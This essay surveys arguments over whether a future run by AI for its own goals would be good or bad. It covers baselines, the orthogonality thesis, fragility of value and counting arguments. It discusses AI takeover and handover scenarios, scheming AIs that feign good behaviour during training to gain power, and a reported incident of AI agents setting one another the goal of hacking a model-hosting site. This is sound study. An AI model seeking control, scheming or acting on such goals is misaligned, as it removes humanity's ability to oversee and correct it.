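# Would a Future Run by AI for Its Own Goals Be Good or Bad, and Who Has to Prove It?

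## What the question asks and what counts as good or bad

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may one day run civilisation according to its own goals, with humans extinct or no longer in charge. Philosophers, AI researchers and people who study the long-term future disagree about how good or bad that would be. Some think such a future would by default be almost worthless, however rich and inventive the civilisation became. Others think a civilisation of AIs could be as good as a human one, or better. Still others fear it could be worse than an empty universe.

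The answer affects how much people should be willing to give up to prevent an AI-run future. Someone who expects that future to be worthless has more reason to accept long delays and large sacrifices than someone who expects it to be nearly as good as the human alternative, at least where the distant future is concerned. The fate of people alive today is a separate matter. But part of the disagreement is about what "good" means. Two people can agree on every fact about an imagined AI civilisation and still disagree on whether it is good, because they are comparing it with different things.

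### Goals of an AI's own

Researchers commonly say an AI has a goal when it keeps steering events toward some outcome despite obstacles. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a chess program, which works toward checkmate whatever its opponent does, whether or not it "wants" to win. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, treats having a goal as a matter of degree. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature, but if it is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep cooling the room it used to warm. An agent in a fuller sense would notice the change and adapt. Humans are further along this scale because they choose their goals and revise them over decades.

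One old objection is that software cannot have goals at all, and that any goal belongs to the person operating it. Levine grants this for calculators and compilers, and answers it for AI agents with an incident of July 2026, in which hundreds of them took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Another AI agent had given them that goal; no human had. A different objection appears in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026): a language model may answer different users inconsistently, and may only be reproducing statistical patterns, which would count against its having real beliefs and desires. The reply there is that some of its internal states could do the work of beliefs anyway, as a by-product of training. The objection matters less here than it might elsewhere, because a system too inconsistent to have goals could hardly steer a civilisation by them. (A crowd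 of such systems might still leave the future steered by nobody.)

For this question, a goal is the AI's own if people can no longer change it by changing their minds. This is slightly different from being unaligned, which means having goals other than those the AI's makers or users wanted it to have. An unaligned AI's goals can be good or bad. For example, an AI built to serve a tyrant would be unaligned if it turned out to be kind.

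### Four cases

What happens to humans in an AI catastrophe can vary independently of what the AI is trying to do, though accounts often conflate the two. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses for good any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. Disempowered people might still be alive, and even prosperous. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales draws a similar distinction between "disenfranchisement", the loss of influence over civilisation, and "incapacitation", the loss of people's power to build decent lives for themselves, and somebody could suffer one without the other.

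Crossing the fate of humans with the character of the AI's values gives four cases.

| | AI values close to human ones | AI values far from human ones |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans gone** | Successors keep up friendship, art and inquiry, with no people among them | Successors turn the reachable universe to some purpose that people would find alien |
| **Humans alive, not in charge** | People live in a civilisation they might have chosen but cannot redirect | People live on in a protected corner while the rest goes to the alien purpose |

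A successor, here, is an AI civilisation that takes humanity's place, whether or not humans survive.

In the columns, "close to human values" could mean close to what people want today or to what they would want after long reflection, and people disagree with one another on both. Values can also be close to human ones without being good. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research institute that works on the transition to advanced AI, points out that people today keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery. An AI that faithfully copied human values might do the same, while one with rather different values might not.

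### Takeover and handover

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes. In a handover, people deliberately give them lasting control over the direction of civilisation. The opposite of both is human direction, where people, or institutions answerable to them, make the final decisions. This does not require a person to supervise every machine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about even without directly controlling AI systems.

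*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, makes an unusually blunt case for a deliberate handover. It says that before people give up most important decisions, they should have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, and the AIs should have stable preferences, a talent for philosophy, a willingness to change their values for good reasons, and a record of good decisions on smaller matters such as running a company.

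Real events might fit neither description neatly. Levine describes a gradual loss of control in which nobody seizes power or decides to give it away. Levine gives two causes. First, those who delegate to systems they do not understand outcompete and drive out those who refuse. Second, companies, armies and states stay roughly in line with human interests because humans staff them, so their aims may drift as AI agents replace those humans.

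Timing also blurs the line. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes the point when humans have trusted AIs so far that they can't go back from the later point when AIs are visibly making the decisions. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of a race to superintelligence, the point of no return comes around September 2027, but the AIs keep obeying orders from chief executives and politicians for at least several months afterwards. A government that voted for a handover during those months would be ratifying a takeover it could no longer reverse.

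The distinction matters for value because how AIs come to power is evidence about what they are like. An AI that overrode everyone's wishes was at least willing to do so, while one that people tested for years and then chose has passed some filter, though perhaps a poor one. So arguments about one do not automatically apply to the other. People also dispute whether consent matters in itself. That dispute sharpened in autumn 2026, when Teslo (2026) reported in *Handing over humanity* that many people in San Francisco see yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes.

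### Sign, size and the four baselines

"A good future" can mean one that is better than nothing, which concerns the *sign* of its value (positive or negative). It can also mean one that achieves a large share of the value that was achievable, which concerns *size*. A future can easily be good in the first sense but not the second.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) supplies a scale for this. The extinction of all life originating on Earth counts as 0 and the best feasible future as 1, where "best feasible" means about as well as things could go with extraordinary luck, at the 99.99th percentile. Since nobody can count units of goodness, Forethought defines the values in between through gambles. A future scores below 0.5 if an even gamble between the best feasible future and near-term extinction is better than having that future for certain. The scores therefore reflect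 how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for a chance at the best feasible future. Not every moral view allows such comparisons, as the essay concedes, but many do.

Suppose a single AI civilisation has a value of 5 on a scale where an empty universe is 0, a typical future under human direction is 30 and the best possible future is 100. These figures are invented. By the gamble rule, having this civilisation for certain is exactly as good as a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 95 per cent chance of an empty universe. It is also as good as a one-in-six chance of the typical human-directed future and a five-in-six chance of an empty universe.

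Is it good? That depends on the baseline, the alternative with which one compares it.

| Baseline | Value of the baseline | The AI civilisation by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| An empty universe | 0 | 5 better: worth having |
| A future under human direction | 30 | 25 worse: a sixth as good |
| The best possible future | 100 | 95 worse: nearly everything achievable is lost |
| A universe settled by others | 7.5 | 2.5 worse: a net loss to the universe |

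The last row accounts for the possibility that, if nobody from Earth spread to the stars, another civilisation might eventually use the same matter and energy. Forethought put the chance of aliens settling this part of the universe, without intelligent life from Earth, at perhaps about 50%, and supposed for simplicity that two civilisations which met would split the disputed resources equally. An expanding AI civilisation would then take, on average, half of a half, or a quarter, of the resources at stake from others. If the others would have used that quarter as well as humans would, the loss is a quarter of 30, or 7.5. The AI civilisation adds only 5, so its net effect is negative, at −2.5.

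The same point makes a worthless AI civilisation much worse than a dead planet. Forethought accept that an AI that filled space with worthless structures, partly in place of aliens who would have done better, would make a "very negative" difference. When they compare work on making the future flourish with work on preventing a takeover by worthless AIs, they therefore move the zero point to a takeover by non-sentient AIs that spread and pursue something like paperclips. This is convenient and reasonable, but it shows how freely the zero point can move, and "better than nothing" means little until "nothing" is defined. Even human extinction is not quite the same as an empty universe, because Forethought think it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually develop a civilisation. An AI takeover might prevent that too.

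For most decisions, the relevant baseline is a human-directed future, because that is the most likely alternative to AI control. It is also the hardest baseline to estimate, and the example's score of 30 may be far too high. Forethought's illustrative figure for the average value of a future that avoids near-total loss is 10 per cent of the best feasible value. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world optimised for a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of one optimised for the right values, and that an unguided world, the expected result if humans keep control, would have less than a tenth of that. On these guesses, the human-directed future scores below 1, and the imagined AI civilisation, still at 5, is worth more than five times as much. A low opinion of the AI future therefore does not by itself show that the human one is better.

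The word "worthless" also needs a careful definition. Forethought count a future as near zero if its value is within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. The imagined civilisation's value is fifty times that threshold. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) nonetheless lists misaligned takeover beside extinction among the "roughly zero-value futures" that people try to avoid, while the companion essay says that from many perspectives such a takeover is very unlikely to have literally no value. The two statements are compatible only if any value the takeover has is tiny.

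### Whose good

The 5 also presupposes some view about what makes a future valuable. Four families of moral view matter most in this debate:

- Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it.
- Views that count only existing people judge an outcome by how it goes for those who are already alive, so that creating happy new beings adds nothing.
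- Views that give humanity special weight hold that the survival of the human species, or of human ways of life, matters over and above the wellbeing of whoever exists.
- Suffering-focused views give the prevention of suffering priority over the creation of happiness.

A total utilitarian looking at the four cases will ask whether the AIs are moral patients (beings whose interests count morally for their own sake) and how well they and any other moral patients fare. If the AIs flourish in vast numbers, the absence of humans counts little against the outcome. Somebody who counts only existing people cares mainly about the rows of the table, which show who is still alive and how they live. On a suffering-focused view, the scale of a spacefaring civilisation is itself a danger, and Forethought notes that from some such perspectives settling other star systems might be a catastrophe however people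 divided them up. None of these views is eccentric, and people who hold them can disagree about whether the same AI civilisation is good or bad, as well as about how good or bad it is.

### "By default", and the burden of proof

Claims about AI futures are often about what happens "by default", meaning what happens if nobody makes a serious effort to bring about something else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) finds reasonable arguments for expecting takeover as the "default" outcome, by which it means the outcome without concerted efforts to prevent it. Forethought uses a related test for good futures, asking what would happen without serious, coordinated efforts to promote the best outcomes. It helps to ask which effort the speaker is leaving out, because preventing a takeover is a different project from making the future morally excellent. A default also need not be likely,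 since people may make the effort that prevents it.

Whoever bears the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and if nobody supplies any, the other side's view stands. Courts, scientists and safety regulators assign the burden by different rules. How much proof is needed depends on the claim. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that someone who argues that AI might badly disrupt society has less to prove than someone who argues that it might end in extinction or another permanent loss. The same is true of claims about value. In the example, an AI civilisation falls short of the human-directed future if its value is anywhere below 30, but it is worthless only if its value is very close to zero, so showing that it would be worthless takes a much stronger argument.

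The evidence includes conceptual arguments about how intelligence relates to goals, moral theory, models of competition and selection, experiments on present AI systems, the record of human conduct, and forecasts and surveys. All of it is indirect, because no AI civilisation exists to examine, and a full-scale trial might end in lock-in, a state of the world that those who come later can no longer change. Smaller trials provide limited evidence. Levine notes that we generally cannot infer both an agent's goal and its picture of the world from behaviour alone, since many combinations of the two would produce the same actions. For example, a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic may have a bad goal or an inaccurate map. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good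 goals as systems grow more capable, because an AI with other aims may behave well for as long as that serves them. If an AI ran a company well under human supervision, that would show how it acts while people can still switch it off, but not necessarily how it would act otherwise. Even complete and accurate knowledge of an AI-run future would leave part of the question open, since a total utilitarian and someone who gives humanity special weight could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it had gone well.

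## Arguments that a future not shaped by human values is almost worthless

The best-known case for pessimism about an AI-run future needs no data about particular AI systems. Its authors worked out most of it between about 2009 and 2012, before modern language models existed, by reasoning about what intelligence is and what makes a future good. In outline:

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| A highly intelligent AI could have almost any final goal | Logical possibility |
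| The AIs that end up steering the future will have goals that differ from human values | Likelihood |
| They will pursue those goals hard enough to reshape everything within reach | Likelihood |
| A future reshaped for even slightly different values contains almost nothing good | Part moral judgement, part prediction about what hard optimisation produces |

Anyone who accepts all four claims should expect an AI-run future to be worth about as much as an empty universe. Most critics accept the claim in the top row and dispute the other three.

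### Intelligence and final goals

The top row is the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it this standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom's examples are AIs whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate digits of pi indefinitely, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips became the stock example, and writers on AI now use the word for any outcome that people would find pointless.

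The narrow definition of intelligence matters a lot. Suppose there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. Bostrom replies that an AI might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. That may be irrational, but the man could book his painful operations for Tuesdays with great skill. (Whether intelligent agents would tend toward good values anyway is a question about likelihood, and the thesis leaves it open.)

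A few combinations of intelligence and goals fail. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long. More importantly, Bostrom claims only that the other combinations are logically possible, and he lists several ways to predict which goals an AI will have. For example, competent designers might build in the goals they chose, and a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the original's goals.

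*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* argues for a more practical version of the thesis, that if humans can build human-level AIs at all, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals. But this is still a claim about what people could build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the suitably modest conclusion that making an AI very capable does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This counters the view that intelligence alone makes an AI safe, but it does not establish how likely an AI is to have any given goal.

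Bostrom's one claim about practice was that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. In 2012 many people imagined programmers writing down an AI's goals, and a short goal is easier to write down than a long one. The claim is less obvious for systems that learn human concepts from huge amounts of human writing before anyone gives them a task.

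*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects even the top row. It argues that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic because evolution produces intelligence and values together, so that an organism's needs shape what it learns. This seems right about organisms, and Bostrom agrees that evolved aliens would probably care about food, injury and offspring. But evidence about how minds usually arise bears only on how likely these scenarios are, and doesn't show that they are logically impossible. Even if AIs did turn out this way, that would be little comfort, since an agent whose values serve its own survival need not care about anyone else's.

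### A mind that never gets bored

To get from "almost any goal" to "almost no value", the pessimist needs a second idea, the fragility of value. It comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals.)

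Yudkowsky imagines minds that each lack one thing humans value. One has nearly all human values except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another wants the feelings of making a discovery, finding love and helping a friend, but doesn't mind whether any of these things happen. A third makes real discoveries but has no consciousness with which to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible. He concludes, "A single blow and all value shatters," but adds that only some blows would do this.

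Yudkowsky thinks that evolution happened to make humans value novelty for its own sake, and that most possible minds would not. He argues that an intelligent mind need not develop human boredom just because boredom looks useful, since its usefulness justifies only a limited amount of exploring. Suppose somebody moves to a town with a hundred restaurants and expects to eat out for fifty years. If this person cares only about how good each meal is, the best plan is to try new places until the chance of finding a better one no longer justifies the bad dinners along the way, and then to order the same dish for decades. Most people would still want variety at that point, because they also value novelty.

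In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the top three human qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He adds that humans might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few things. This is in tension with the claim that a good future must inherit human values in detail. Many more possible minds would share three broad traits with humans than would have a faithful copy of human morality, though being worth befriending is a lower standard than running the universe well.

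Deleting a whole value is also a large change, but many people take a broader lesson from Yudkowsky, that extreme optimisation for even slightly wrong values leads to a worthless future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for a formal argument for this in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), and the closest he found was "extremal Goodhart", a variant of the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. A museum director who wants more visitors will begin with changes that also make the museum better, such as longer hours and better exhibitions. With unlimited power and no other aim, the director might reroute the city's railway through the lobby so that passengers count as visitors. Attendance and quality favour the same choices over the ordinary range of options, but not at the extreme.

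Applied to AI, the argument is that a superintelligence would search a far larger space of options than anyone has before. If its standard of value is slightly wrong, the arrangement of matter that scores highest by that standard may be no better, by the right standard, than a random arrangement, which is worth nothing. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive. Someone would have to show when and why the options that score highest by one standard score badly by the other, and nobody has done so for most pairs of standards.

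### From many possible goals to a likely one

None of this shows that an AI will have the wrong goals. Pessimists often support that claim with a counting argument. In the general form that *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out, if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Pessimists apply this to AI by arguing that a superintelligence could have a vast range of goals and that only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival, or with a good future, so the AI will probably have goals outside that fraction.

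The argument depends on the condition about strong reasons. Suppose there are a million possible goals and ten of them are good. If all are equally likely, the chance of a good one is 1 in 100,000. If training makes each good goal 100,000 times as likely as each bad one, the chance is about a half, though the number of goals is the same. There is also no natural way to count goals. Someone who treats wanting large paperclips and wanting small ones as different goals can multiply the bad goals at will, and someone else can multiply the good ones in the same way.

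*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) is the best-known attack on this reasoning. It criticises the use of counting to predict scheming, in which an AI feigns good behaviour while it plans to gain power. The counting argument is that schemers could have many kinds of goals and non-schemers only benign ones, so there are more possible schemers and training is more likely to produce one. The same logic would imply that neural networks never work on new data, because for any set of training examples, far more functions fit the examples and fail on new data than fit them and keep working. In practice, trained networks usually do work on new data.

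A defender of the counting argument can answer that engineers once struggled badly with networks that memorised their training examples, and solved this by watching failures and trying again. The defender can add that engineers may not get a second try with a superintelligence's goals. That is a fair reason for worry, but it is a claim about how training will go, and counting goals does not support it.

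Yudkowsky has a better argument for the same conclusion, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. When an AI has false beliefs, it makes wrong predictions and events correct it. Nothing similar corrects an AI whose goals match its designers' wishes in every case they test but differ elsewhere. So as an AI becomes more capable, its beliefs should improve much more reliably than its goals. This explains how an AI's goals could end up wrong, but it does not establish how wrong they will be. If training on human writing already gives AIs roughly human goals, the mismatch in untested cases might be small. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this point against Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who hold that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from human ones. It objects that they support this claim with an analogy to evolution and offer no theory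 that data could refute.

### How narrow the target is

A different argument for a narrow target assumes nothing about AI. In *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 paper in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how many futures would be "mostly great", meaning that they achieve more than half the value of the best feasible future. They conclude that very few would be, unless people make serious and coordinated efforts to bring one about.

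They begin with a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or nearby, wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that harms nobody, with nature restored and very little suffering among animals or digital beings. If a larger flourishing population is better, even this civilisation misses nearly all the value it could have had, because it stays in one solar system. Theories of wellbeing that agree about most practical questions today would also disagree about what a civilisation able to design new kinds of mind should do, and often no option would be safe on every reasonable view. For example, it could fill space with "happiness machines" that feel bliss and have no autonomy or growth. This would be magnificent if only experience matters, but it may lose almost all value if friendship and knowledge matter too. A civilisation that chose rich, striving lives instead would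 make an equally large mistake if experience was all that counted.

Forethought call a moral view "fussy" if it rates few futures as close to the best, and "easygoing" if it rates many that way. Nearly all the views they examine are fussy, for different reasons.

| Moral view | What a mostly great future requires |
|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Most reachable resources, put to something very close to the best use |
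| The value of the whole universe has a ceiling | The same in practice, since anything Earth adds is tiny beside the whole |
| The difference our civilisation makes has a low ceiling, with goods and bads counted separately | Almost no bads: one part in 10²² of the resources can be too many |
| The same low ceiling, with bads subtracted from goods first | A modest surplus of good, so this view is easygoing |

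On the view in the first row, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. The view in the last row oddly implies that if a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel some larger number of happy galaxies, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star lifts the total from "as good as extinction" to "mostly great". Forethought take this as a reason to doubt the view. Someone confident that the common-sense utopia *is* mostly great could equally accept this implication and keep the view.

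Forethought suggest that a single flaw could do so much damage because value may work like a product of many factors. For example, there might be ten independent dimensions of value, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each scored from 0 to 1, with the scores multiplied together.

| How the ten dimensions turn out | Value as the average | Value as the product |
|---|---|---|
| Each 80 per cent right | 0.80 | 0.11 |
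| Each 50 per cent right | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Nine perfect, one at zero | 0.90 | 0 |

In the first row, ten dimensions at 0.8 each multiply to 0.107. A civilisation would have to get every dimension about 93 per cent right to reach half of the possible value. The last row represents Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom.

Averaging how well a future does on each good makes sense when one good can make up for another, or when a flaw stays in one place. For example, a civilisation that wastes a fifth of its galaxies and uses the rest perfectly keeps four-fifths of the value. Multiplying makes sense when each good depends on the others. Total utilitarians already multiply, because total wellbeing is the number of beings times their average wellbeing, so more planets add nothing if there are no conscious beings. Forethought compares this to the life of someone with severe depression that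 goes well in every other way, which may be closer to an ordinary life than to the best ones.

One way to choose between the models is to set a dimension to zero and ask how much value is left. Many people would say that a future without consciousness has no value. Someone who cares only about experience would say that a future without variety loses nothing, as long as the identical lives are all blissful. Real values are probably a mixture of the two models, and the result depends on the mixture. If two of the ten dimensions are multiplied by the average of the other eight, then getting each one 80 per cent right gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, which just counts as mostly great.

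The amount of value lost also depends on whether errors are correlated. In Forethought's toy model, five factors take independent random values between 0 and 1, and their expected product is about 0.03. If all five always had the same value, the expected product would be about 0.17. An AI that learned one human value well probably learned others well too, so assuming independence likely exaggerates the loss.

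The multiplicative model applies equally to futures directed by humans. If humans would get each of the ten dimensions 90 per cent right and AIs 80 per cent, the human future is worth 0.35 and the AI one 0.11. If both would get 80 per cent, the two futures are worth the same. So a narrow target favours human direction only to the extent that humans aim better. They might, since people can hit narrow targets when they try. Very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, but aircraft are common because people tried to build them. Pessimists think unaligned AIs would be trying to do something else.

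A future with a low score need not be bleak. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren, because our own world with all the harm removed might score about as low. Someone who relies on *No Easy Eutopia* to call an AI future "almost worthless" may therefore be describing a place that is wonderful by present standards, whereas Yudkowsky means something worse, a future whose loss nobody would mourn.

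### Whether small errors are fatal

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be catastrophic. (X-risk means existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss.) People would probably disagree somewhat even after long reflection, so "human values" covers a range, and one person might reach different values within it depending on how the reflection went. An AI whose values fell inside that range would be no worse, in expectation, than rule by another human. Anyone arguing that AI would be catastrophic therefore has to show how far outside the range its values would fall, and nobody knows what distance would be catastrophic.

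Grace also thinks Yudkowsky's examples involve the wrong kind of mistake. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as a person trying to write down human values might leave out boredom. Grace asks for an example of a goal that is disastrous, yet so close to human values that an AI would have it after extensive training. She asks whether a slightly different concept of justice would qualify, or a little more weight on satisfaction relative to joy. She makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation, because it might pretend to have the intended goals during training, and its real goals could then be almost anything.

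Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work already deals with such objections, or that they disappear under a slightly different version of the argument. A more specific answer to the face analogy follows from extremal Goodhart. An image generator produces typical faces, whereas the worry is about an agent that searches for whatever its learned standard ranks highest. When researchers have searched for the images that a recognition program most confidently classifies as some object, they have often found patterns that no person would recognise as anything.

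Much therefore depends on whether AIs would maximise at all, and Grace has doubts about that too. A system can reliably push toward a result without taking every opportunity to bring it about. An AI that works to make Walmart profitable might forecast sales and plan strategy without ever considering whether to manipulate everybody's brains. If maximisers with slightly wrong goals wreck their users' plans, companies have a reason to buy systems that maximise less. This argument is persuasive for the next few product generations, while AIs still have to please customers. It is weaker for a civilisation in which AIs decide what to build next, because no human buyers are left to reject the maximisers.

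### Whose values

The argument can sound like prejudice in favour of one's own species. Yudkowsky expected this objection, and wrote in *Value is Fragile* that if things go right, the future will look like a galaxy of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures. Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, made the same reply at more length in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). He distinguishes people's selfish tastes, such as a liking for vanilla ice cream, from their inclusive wishes, such as that everyone should have ice cream they enjoy and that alien minds should get whatever satisfies aliens. He cares very much whether AIs share the inclusive wishes, but not whether they share the selfish tastes.

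Soares illustrates the difference with a parable in which humans meet the Horde of an Ant Queen, who wants to kill them and lay eggs in their corpses. The humans ask whether it isn't the nature of sentient life to respect other sentient life. "No," her drones reply, "that's a you thing." In a second story, an AI kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows that nobody is there to watch. Soares thinks the shows are worth nothing, even though they are complex and no two are alike.

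This answers the charge of parochialism, because tolerance of strange minds is itself a value that some minds hold and others lack. A tolerant person therefore has as much reason as anyone to care what AIs want. But this does not show that AIs will lack such tolerance, and Soares says he is stating his position, not arguing for it. The puppet shows also depend on the separate assumption that the AI is unconscious.

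The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) that humanity's descendants were never going to share our values. Human cultures vary enormously and have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic change, which he expects to become more than fifty times faster within about a century. More powerful descendants with alien values might therefore arrive within the lifetimes of people now alive. Hanson sees three differences if one AI rapidly improves itself and takes over: the descendants are made of metal, change comes faster, and a single AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. He questions whether the material matters much. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes the readiness to treat AIs as outsiders partly to prejudice and partly to fear of change, made worse by ignorance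 of what future AIs will be like.

Hanson expects AIs to resemble humans because people will design them for human roles and hold them to human laws. Carlsmith replies that AIs can fit into an economy without sharing its members' values, and that human laws may not bind AIs that hold most of the power. He also argues that if Hanson is right that human values will drift until the result looks worthless to us, even on reflection, then anyone who cares about the future has more reason to steer it, including by steering AI. Almost any being, even one that wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad of whatever process gave it its values, so if people today are glad that the ancient Greeks failed to fix everybody's values, that is weak evidence that the change was good. Carlsmith thinks it better to ask whether the Greeks themselves would approve of the change after reflection. Aristotle, for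 example, might have come to agree that slavery was wrong. Hanson can't appeal to that possibility, because he holds that reasoning has little to do with how values change.

The part of Hanson's objection that still holds is a reason to expect less of a human-directed future, which is the baseline people compare an AI civilisation with. It gives no reason to think an AI civilisation would be good.

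*An Even Deeper Atheism* takes this further. By "atheism" Carlsmith means mistrust of any values but one's own, and he points out that extremal Goodhart sets no limit on how small a difference in values can be fatal. Some of his friends would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with perfect experiences inside a machine. If they still thought so on reflection, then by Yudkowsky's examples they would be as bad as paperclip maximisers. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure would each find the other's universe worthless. Pushed to the limit, the argument leaves a person unable to trust anyone else's values, or even their own future values, which could change after they read a book or fall in love.

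Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If so, something must keep small differences between people's values from making the future almost worthless. Perhaps humans would converge on the same values after reflection, though he calls this a convenient and so far undefended hypothesis. Or perhaps people want only a limited amount for themselves, and their more generous values would guide what they do beyond that. This raises the question of whether an AI's appetite could be limited too. Whatever the explanation is for humans, it might also apply to some AIs, and a pessimist has to say why it wouldn't.

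Carlsmith suspects that much of the trouble comes from imagining a single agent that takes over everything and optimises without restraint. Such an agent would be alarming whoever it was. People have never needed identical values to live together, because laws and rivals limit what each of them can do. But a balance of power among AIs would not be enough, since they might fight and trade over staples and thumbtacks and produce nothing else. He concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, but don't need to control everything. If so, a future could contain a great deal of value even if no set of values was exactly right, provided that some of those who hold power care about the right things.

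## Arguments that intelligent agents would come to good values on their own

If a future can hold a great deal of value as long as some of those in power care about the right things, it matters whether AIs would come to care about those things on their own. An AI might work out what is right by reasoning, as it might work out a theorem. It might adopt moral norms because cooperation benefits it. Or many AIs with different aims might reflect and bargain their way to a good outcome. The first of these arguments, in its strongest form, contradicts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The other two are compatible with the thesis because they concern what AIs are likely to want.

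### Finding out what is right

The argument has three premises:

1. Some moral claims are true, whatever anyone happens to want.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. An agent that knows what is right will do it.

If all three claims hold, a superintelligence will do what is right. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) calls their combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute each one.

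If the first premise, moral realism, is true, the second looks plausible. Bostrom (2006) argues in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* that if ethics is a matter of thinking, a superintelligence could easily do it better than humans. This is open to some doubt, since good reasoning might only make an agent's outlook more consistent, and a cruel outlook can be perfectly consistent. But the hardest step in the argument is from knowing what is right to doing it.

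Yudkowsky, now a leading pessimist, once took that step without noticing. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he recalls his reasoning in 1997. He believed that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning and, having failed to find it themselves, build a superintelligence to find it. He thought that anyone who objected that the machine would wipe out humanity must believe either that doing so is right or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine isn't wrong. *Singularity*, a 1998 mailing-list post by Zenarchy, quotes him still urging programmers to make an AI look for correct answers instead of giving it a particular set.

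Yudkowsky later pointed out that the cancelling trick works equally well if every outcome is worth 100. His deeper mistake had been to think that "should" binds any mind that works it out. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* he attacks the idea this relies on, that a ghost in the machine could read the machine's code, find it unreasonable and override it. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he adds that a mind must already be running some particular computation even to decide to think about morality. His change of mind doesn't refute his old view, but it shows that someone could accept the whole 1997 argument for building the machine, and believe the machine would discover the meaning of life, without having any reason to expect it to act on the discovery.

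### Whether knowing is enough

Internalists hold that moral judgements motivate by their nature, so that anyone who sincerely judges that stealing is wrong is at least somewhat less inclined to steal. Kant held that more rational beings would see the moral law more clearly and be more strongly motivated by it. Externalists deny any necessary connection between moral judgement and motivation, and Hume thought that a belief cannot motivate anyone without a desire. Externalists can point to the many people who agree that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

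An internalist can answer that some of these people are motivated to give, but too weakly to act on it, and that the rest don't really judge that they ought to give, but only repeat what others call right. This answer protects internalism but weakens the argument about AI. A machine might likewise predict every human moral verdict without making any moral judgements in the internalist's sense, so it is doubtful whether the machine would discover moral truths at all.

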